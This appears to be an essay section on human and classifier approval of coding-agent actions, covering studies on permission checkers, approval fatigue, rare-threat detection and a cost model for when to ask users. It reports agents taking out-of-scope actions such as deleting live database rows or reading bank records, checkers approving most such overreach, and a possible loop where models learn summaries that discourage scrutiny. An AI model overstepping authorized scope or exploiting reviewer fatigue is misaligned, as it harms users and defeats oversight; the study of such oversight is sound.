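Clearly dangerous commands are probably the easiest for a classifier to recognise. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed many of the risky actions. They don't consider this miss rate comparable with Anthropic's figures for ordinary use.

A later study on the same set of tasks, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. It examined the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of these cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without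 saying that colleagues' files should stay.

When the researchers wrote the limits into the request and had the checkers judge the same actions again, the share approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Replacing the checker with a stronger model brought no such improvement. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents no longer proposed any out-of-scope actions.

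Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions rarely are. Still, the result identifies something a user can contribute that a classifier can't, which is knowledge of what she meant. So a short question about scope at the start of a task may be more useful than many later questions about single commands.

### Approvals in real use

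The 3% rejection rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also reject only 3% if the other 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The trial is better evidence of inattention. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects 3% of prompts rejects 30 times as many as necessary and may still approve the dangerous one.

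By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

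These data are observational, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Someone about to change a live system has good reason to switch to manual approval, as the engineer at Gusto does, so manual sessions may involve riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. If both modes had the same total number of sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, 63 harmful sessions in each flagged group would produce exactly these rates of 6.3% and 2.4%. The session data are consistent with the trial, but they can't show on their own that auto mode is safer.

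### A game with more threats

People did much better in a public browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports that over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate.

| Kind of threat | Share missed |
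|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Access beyond what the task needs | 35.0% |

Some of this success came from blocking too many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked some harmless commands about half of the time. At the other extreme, 7% approved everything. Players also missed more threats towards the end of a run, although Wauters notes that they may have been rushing as time ran out.

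About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas each of Anthropic's testers encountered just one among many routine prompts. The same evidence should persuade a reviewer less when threats are rare. If a command is ten times as likely to come from an agent that has gone wrong as from one working normally, the chance that it is a threat would be about 84% in the game, but only about 1% if one command in 1,000 is a threat. A reviewer who approves whatever is probably safe will approve the command in the second case, even though a 1% chance of losing a database is worth a closer look.

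Psychologists have studied this problem in people who search images for rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that misses can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, not because they become worse at telling targets from other things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

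Rarity probably does not explain the whole gap between the game and the trial. Players missed 11.7% of the game's obviously destructive commands. Testers missed 86.4% of the trial's clearly dangerous commands, which are the closest match. The players knew that threats were coming and scored points for catching them, while the testers were busy coding and had no warning. Caruso and colleagues add that in several experiments, rarity had an effect only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Someone who approves commands all day gets a weak version of this feedback, because nearly every approval turns out fine.

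Another experiment suggests that people approve bad actions even when these are common. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of this overreach. Many of the actions would have looked helpful, so a careful reader might have approved them if they weren't checking whether the task called for them.

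### Approval fatigue

After many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for building the classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity considers it a core weakness. According to The Next Web, an Amazon security executive argues that human approval fails quickly.

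The underlying problem long predates language models. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who monitor automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to catch whatever the automation gets wrong. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

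Bainbridge proposed an automatic alarm for rare faults. An approval prompt is a kind of alarm because it interrupts the user and requires an answer, so the half-hour limit on watching doesn't apply to it directly. But an alarm that sounds for every routine command soon gives the user no useful information. A classifier that interrupts only for suspicious actions is closer to Bainbridge's proposal, but someone still has to notice when the alarm itself stops working, a problem she also raised.

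Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this history to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while following a fast stream of agent activity and judging each request. Over time she does less of the work herself and loses the skill she needs to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

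Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to prevent fatigue. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and can't establish the cause, but it doesn't support the idea that warnings alone will make people careful.

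Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while it works. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to adapt, but by approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often, so their behaviour gives little reason to expect practice to make people better at approving. The claim about lost skills is less certain. Much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, and a decline within a single session, as in Anthropic's trial, is more likely to reflect tiredness or boredom.

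Their remedies include grouping related actions into one review, asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, giving them breaks, rotating staff and planting known errors to test attention. They also recommend removing targets that reward quick approval, which give reviewers a reason to approve actions without reading them.

### When asking is worth it

Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of interrupting her. Asking prevents an average loss of *q* × *r* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

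*q* × *r* × *L* > *k*.

This is the rule for placing automatic checks, applied to a human reviewer. It assumes that a refusal prevents the whole loss and that the reviewer never refuses a good action. If she refuses a share *f* of good actions, at a cost of *m* each, the right-hand side becomes *k* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *m*. The game's players refused many safe commands, so the added term can matter.

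*Aegis OS* (2026), which describes software for controlling coding agents, assumes that a person answers each approval request in five seconds. At $30 an hour, that costs about four cents per request. A clerk needs longer to review a refund properly, and 30 seconds would cost 25 cents.

Suppose, as before, that one in 200 of the agent's refunds is wrong, and that a wrong payment loses $1,500 if the refund is large and $15 if it is small. The agent pays 20 large refunds and 180 small ones a day. For a small refund, the expected loss, *q* × *L*, is 7.5 cents. Asking the clerk costs 25 cents, so it isn't worthwhile even if she catches every error. For a large refund, the expected loss is $7.50. Asking her prevents an average loss of $1.28 if she catches 17% of errors and 38 cents if she catches 5%, so it is worthwhile at either rate.

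The manager may still want the clerk to approve everything, to be safe. If the clerk catches 17% of errors in her first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that, and large refunds arrive evenly through the day, her average catch rate over 200 requests is 8%.

| | Ask about the 20 large refunds | Ask about all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average catch rate | 17% | 8% |
| Daily loss prevented on large refunds | $25.50 | $12.00 |
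| Daily loss prevented on small refunds | $0.00 | $1.08 |
| Clerk's time | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| Net result | $20.50 gained | $36.92 lost |

Asking for approval ten times as often gives the shop about half the protection, because checking small refunds leaves less attention for the large ones. Splitting the requests among four clerks, with 50 each, would keep the catch rate at 17% and prevent $27.80 in losses a day. That is only $2.30 more than asking about the large refunds alone, and it would take an extra $45 of staff time.

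A needless request therefore costs more than the clerk's time. If the catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, each request would lower it by 0.24 percentage points. With $150 of expected losses from the day's remaining large refunds, a needless request first thing in the morning would cost 36 cents in lost protection, plus 25 cents for the clerk's time. These catch rates come from people approving computer commands, and a clerk reading refunds may do better or tire more slowly, but the lost protection would still matter if the clerk's attention fell quickly enough.

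A coding agent can reach 50 approval requests quickly. *Aegis OS* reports that, in records of real sessions, ordinary lists of permitted commands still interrupted the user on 28.54% of tool calls, which would put the fiftieth request at about call 175. In a simulated test, asking for a single approval at the end of each task cut interruptions to one in every 30 calls, which would put the fiftieth request at call 1,500. This works only if the software keeps the agent's changes in a separate workspace until the user approves them.

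An agent that asks only at the end may already have acted on a wrong assumption, which Wu and colleagues point out can create work that somebody has to fix later. The loss *L* should include that work, which favours asking early about anything that later steps depend on. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

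The shop can also have a classifier screen every action and show the clerk only those it flags. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the safe ones. About one flagged action in 12 is then dangerous, so the clerk has more reason to look closely. But if she can overrule the classifier and refuses only two thirds of the dangerous actions she sees, as the game's players did, the two together stop 59% of dangerous actions. The classifier alone would stop 89% if every action it flagged were blocked. For actions that should never happen, the software should refuse outright. Anthropic offers such rules, and users can get around them only by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

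### Responsibility and learning

Defenders of human approval can reply that it assigns responsibility as well as catching mistakes. If the shop sends $900 to the wrong person, its records should show who approved the payment, and a clerk who knows her name is on the record may read more carefully. A customer who disputes a refusal can also reasonably expect that a person made the decision and can explain it.

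But making someone responsible for a job doesn't give them the means to do it. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "very boring but very responsible" and said it gives people no chance to acquire or keep the skills it requires. If a clerk would catch only one bad payment in seven, her signature on the other six mainly determines who gets blamed. Much of that blame belongs to whoever decided to send her 200 requests a day. The shop can assign responsibility more fairly by naming the manager who set the limits on automatic payments and asking clerks to sign only for cases they have time to examine.

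Approving actions may also teach users what the agent does. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see and review. A new user who approves each command for a week learns which files the agent opens and which tools it prefers. She can then set better limits and may recognise unusual behaviour later. The when-to-ask rule leaves this benefit out. If an approval teaches the user something worth *u* dollars, the left-hand side becomes *q* × *r* × *L* + *u*, so a request can be worthwhile even if the action is almost certainly safe.

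That extra value falls with repetition, since a user learns very little from the hundredth request to run the same test. Bainbridge also argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and approving a command often gives the user neither. The clerk would learn more from a log of the agent's work, or from a weekly review of finished cases with the wrong ones marked. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired.

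The shop can measure how often its clerks catch wrong refunds by planting some among the real ones, with the software set never to pay them. If clerks refuse 30 out of 40, their catch rate is about 75%, give or take 13 points. The rate for real errors is probably lower, because planting errors makes them more common and clerks come to expect them. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a system fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it, so the shop should tell clerks that test cases exist and reveal each one afterwards.

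Planting errors is better for measuring attention than for restoring it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. If the clerks' catch rate is low, the shop should first cut the number of approval requests and move whatever it can into code, such as the rule that refunds go only to the original card.
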